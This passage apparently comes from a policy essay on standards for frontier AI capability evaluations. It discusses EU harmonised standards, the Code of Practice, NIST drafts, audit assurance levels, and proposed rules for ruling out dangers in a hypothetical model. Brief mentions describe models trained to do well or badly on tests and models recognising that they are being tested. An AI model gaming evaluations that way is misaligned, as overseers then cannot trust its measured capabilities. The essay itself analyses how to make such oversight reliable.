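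Hurwitz and Lu quote Article 40, which applies the presumption only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements or obligations." According to Digital Policy Alert, EN 18286 became applicable as a harmonised standard on October 14, 2026. A company that follows it can presume that its quality management is adequate, but gains no presumption about a test the standard doesn't cover. The standard is for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the other harmonised standards in development the same way.

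Article 40 could also apply to general-purpose models like Larkfield's, once suitable standards exist. In the meantime, the EU has a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A developer can use the Code to show that it complies with the Act, but doesn't get the presumption that comes with a harmonised standard. Developers that don't sign must show the Commission that they comply in some other adequate way.

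The Code is the most useful of these texts for judging a rule-out. Signatories promise model evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art", which the Code defines as the forefront of research and technology, beyond best practice. The International Network notes that the Code's third appendix requires evaluations to be internally valid and reproducible, with results that hold outside the test. Developers must also reduce the risk that a test misses what the model can do, and they must elicit its capabilities at least as well as realistic attackers could.

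A reviewer can use that last duty to assess the dispute over Larkfield's three weeks. A thief who can reach the model only through Larkfield's website can't train it further, so Larkfield might not need further training to match the thief. The case for further training would be much stronger if Larkfield planned to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because then anyone could train it. Even if people can reach the model only through the website, further training might reveal an ability that better prompts could also draw out, and the Code calls for developers to guard against missing such an ability.

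The Code also covers acceptable risk but lets the developer set the level. A signatory must define measurable tiers of risk, justify them, and go ahead only if it finds the remaining risk acceptable. It must also add a safety margin for uncertainty, including the chance that its tests drew out too little of the model's ability. The Code doesn't say how large the margin should be, but a reviewer could still fault a company that had none. Larkfield seems to have left no margin, treating fifteen as the model's true limit.

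"State-of-the-art" is harder to apply where experts disagree. A single plain prompt is clearly not the forefront of research, but evaluators who disagree about whether to train a model further on hacking will also disagree about whether the state of the art includes that training.

### No public level of acceptable risk

The table sorts the main texts by what they prescribe.

| Text | Status in late 2026 | What it prescribes | Level of danger it fixes |
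|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Published 2023 | Process | The company sets its own |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Published 2023 | Process, as guidance | None |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Version 1.0, 2023 | Process | None |
| NIST AI 800-1, on misuse | Second public draft, January 2025 | Process | None |
| EN 18286, on quality management | Harmonised standard since October 2026 | Process | None |
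| CEN and CENELEC draft on risk management | Draft | Process | The company sets its own |
| NIST AI 800-2, on benchmarks | Initial public draft, January 2026 | Test method | None |
| International Network guide | Published July 2026 | Test method | None |
| NIST SP 2400-801, on uplift | Open for comment until February 2027 | Test method | None announced |
| EU Code of Practice | Published July 2025 | Process and test method | The developer sets its own, plus a margin |

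Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, directs US national security agencies to build a classified test of hacking ability and name the models that pass a classified threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that the government then asks participating developers for access for up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model. The threshold therefore identifies models that the government wants to examine, but it doesn't set how much risk the public should accept from them.

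Secrecy is useful here because a developer could train a model to do well or badly on a published test, and attackers might learn something from it. But an outside reviewer can't compare Larkfield's decision with a secret threshold. The same article objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside would catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centers assess the standards, since they don't depend on developers' money. The White House has also kept its voluntary testing framework secret, although it finished the document in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

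Other fields publish levels of acceptable risk. HSE, the British regulator, treats a yearly risk of death of one in a million as broadly acceptable, and one in 10,000 as about the most that a member of the public should bear from an industrial hazard. A similar figure for frontier AI would set how large a risk of hospital break-ins people should have to live with, which no evaluator can decide. It would not settle Larkfield's case by itself, because the optimist and the pessimist differed by a factor of 500 over how much a month of testing would reduce the risk, and each could claim that the limit supported their position.

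A government could instead specify a level of ability, such as a success rate on a named set of exercises, which reviewers could apply much more easily. They would still need reason to believe that the exercises resembled real attacks, and the level would go out of date as soon as the exercises did.

### Standards for auditors and verifiers

The Code of Practice requires outside evaluators in many cases, but a developer can do without them if, for example, it looks for qualified ones and finds none. The Frontier Model Forum says outside evaluators' results are hard to compare because the evaluators share no technical standards.

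*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and dozens of co-authors, proposes four AI Assurance Levels that describe how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. At higher levels, they rely less on the company's claims and examine the whole organization, including its computing hardware, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions. An audit at the highest level, AAL-4, could rule out significant deception by the company.

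The proposal recommends AAL-1, roughly the best of current practice, for frontier AI generally. The most advanced developers should soon reach AAL-2, at which auditors see more private information and rely less on the company's statements. AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet feasible, so no auditor could promise today that a developer had hidden nothing important.

An audit can provide a high level of assurance about the facts without showing that a model is safe. An AAL-4 audit might establish that Larkfield's model completed fifteen exercises, that nobody suppressed a better result and that the security team sincerely thought the practice networks were easy. The auditor would still have to decide whether fifteen was too many. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors compare a company's conduct with its own policies, regulations and industry best practice, but auditors can't yet answer that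 question from any of these.

The proposal does more to keep auditors honest. Companies would have to disclose their financial ties to an auditor, and standard terms would stop them from shopping for a lenient one. A nonprofit body would check the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, much as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board oversees American financial auditors.

Some legislators want to license private verifiers and reward the companies that use them. California's SB 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general designate private organizations to certify AI models. An early version gave developers of certified models a defense in injury lawsuits. Supporters often call the certifiers independent verification organizations.

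Licensed verifiers could build expertise faster than a legislature can and revise their tests without a new law. But, as under a safe harbor like Ohio's, a developer might defeat a claim with a certificate that had little to do with its mistake. Verifiers who compete for customers also have a reason to keep their tests easy. A certificate should therefore protect a developer only if the verifier examined the particular judgment that went wrong, and legislators would need to say what that examination must include.

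### What a standard could contain now

A standards body could write useful requirements for rule-outs without deciding which test is best or how much risk is acceptable. It could start by addressing omissions that evaluators already find hard to defend.

A standard could set a minimum for elicitation. Testers would switch off the safeguards, give the model the usual tools, and run it with at least two budgets, the larger perhaps ten times the smaller. If the score was still rising at the larger budget, they would have to continue testing or report the result as a lower bound and not rely on it alone for a rule-out. Competent evaluators disagree about further training, so the standard could require a written reason for leaving it out. Larkfield could then skip the three weeks, but it couldn't stop after a day without checking whether a second day helped.

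Reports would have to include every attempt, the scoring rule and a margin of error. More attempts would narrow the margin, but it covers only chance, so testers would also describe anything that could make the whole test misleading however many attempts they ran, such as unrealistic networks or signs that the model recognized the test.

Before testing, the developer would write down what score would prevent it from ruling out a danger. To rule the danger out, it would then have to show that the top of the score's confidence interval, not just the score, fell below that line. Suppose Larkfield had set its line at half of the exercises. Its score of fifteen out of forty, or 37.5 percent, is below the line, but the interval reaches 53 percent, so Larkfield couldn't rule out the danger. It would need to have thirteen successes or fewer, or to run more exercises. Larkfield would still choose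 the line, and might choose a lenient one, but it couldn't move the line after seeing the score. Anthropic would have had to decide beforehand how many worrying answers in its staff survey would stop the rule-out for Claude Opus 4.6.

A rule-out also needs an expiry date, because an unchanged model can become more dangerous when someone writes a better hacking scaffold or computing gets cheaper. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that audit findings state their assumptions and lapse automatically when an important one fails. A standard could make a rule-out lapse after six months, or sooner if the developer gave the model new tools or let customers train it. Larkfield would then have to test again or add safeguards. This works for a model that runs on Larkfield's own computers. If Larkfield had published the weights, it couldn't take them back when the rule-out expired, so the standard should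 require a wider margin before weights are published.

These numbers are only examples, and a committee would need evidence to choose better ones. AISI's and Irregular's experiments with larger budgets provide some evidence on elicitation. There is almost no evidence for the six-month figure, so a committee would have to choose it as a precaution and revise it later.

### Objections to writing one now

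Writing immature methods into a standard may entrench them. Surgeons kept performing radical mastectomies for decades partly because the profession was too committed to them to test the alternative. An AI standard that named a particular benchmark could do similar damage, since developers would keep using the benchmark after it saturated. Rules about what a developer must show carry less of this risk. For example, a standard could require developers to check whether a score is still rising, whichever test they use.

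A minimum standard still carries some risk, because companies tend to treat the minimum as enough. If the standard called for a tenfold increase in budget, few developers would pay for a hundredfold one. American courts could still ask for more, as long as legislators didn't make compliance a complete defense. The International Network was also cautious about the minimum because outside evaluators often have little money, so it left open whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice. A strict minimum might suit Larkfield but exclude a small nonprofit that wanted to check Larkfield's work.

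Regulated companies are bound to influence the drafting of standards because they know most about the subject. NIST based its benchmark draft partly on its experience of working with leading developers. Anyone could comment on the draft, and researchers at Princeton University did (*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft*, 2026). But NIST didn't plan to publish the comments, so outsiders may never learn what developers asked it to change. Publishing them would take little effort. It would also help to have evaluators, including developers' staff, advise on elicitation while a public body decides how much risk is acceptable, since developers' expertise gives them no special claim to make that decision.

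CEN and CENELEC set up the committee JTC 21 in June 2021, and its risk management standard was still a draft five years later. To speed things up, the two bodies decided in October 2025 that they could skip the final vote and publish if the public comment stage goes well (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). The published version won't reflect the comments, which the committee will deal with in the next version. This is a significant drawback for a standard that gives companies a presumption of conformity, because they could rely on a flaw that a commenter had already pointed out.

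Government institutes work faster. AISI published technical guidance on gaps in frontier evaluation in October 2026 (Daws, *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*, 2026), and NIST has released several drafts this year. But the institutes don't always produce finished documents. The network's July guide still linked to the January draft of NIST AI 800-2. One solution is to put the lasting duties in a formal standard and let an institute update the numbers, such as the minimum computing budget, every few months.

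Choi makes a more basic complaint, calling NIST's documents on software security "un-standards" because they give organizations a flexible way to think about risk without setting a requirement that anyone can measure them against. The complaint also applies to the AI Risk Management Framework, under which each organization decides how much risk it will tolerate, and to NIST's August 2026 draft of TEVV-Athlon, a four-stage method for building custom evaluations. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) presents TEVV-Athlon as an alternative to "one-size-fits-all tests." Two developers could follow the method faithfully, build different tests and reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

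NIST could reply that a flexible document is the honest choice when nobody knows what to require. That defense is fair for questions such as how much further training is enough, but weak for questions that evaluators have largely settled. It is useful to check whether a company could fail a draft standard. Larkfield could hardly fail a requirement to manage its risks appropriately. It would fail a requirement for a longer run whenever the score might still be rising, and a reviewer could establish the failure from the test records.
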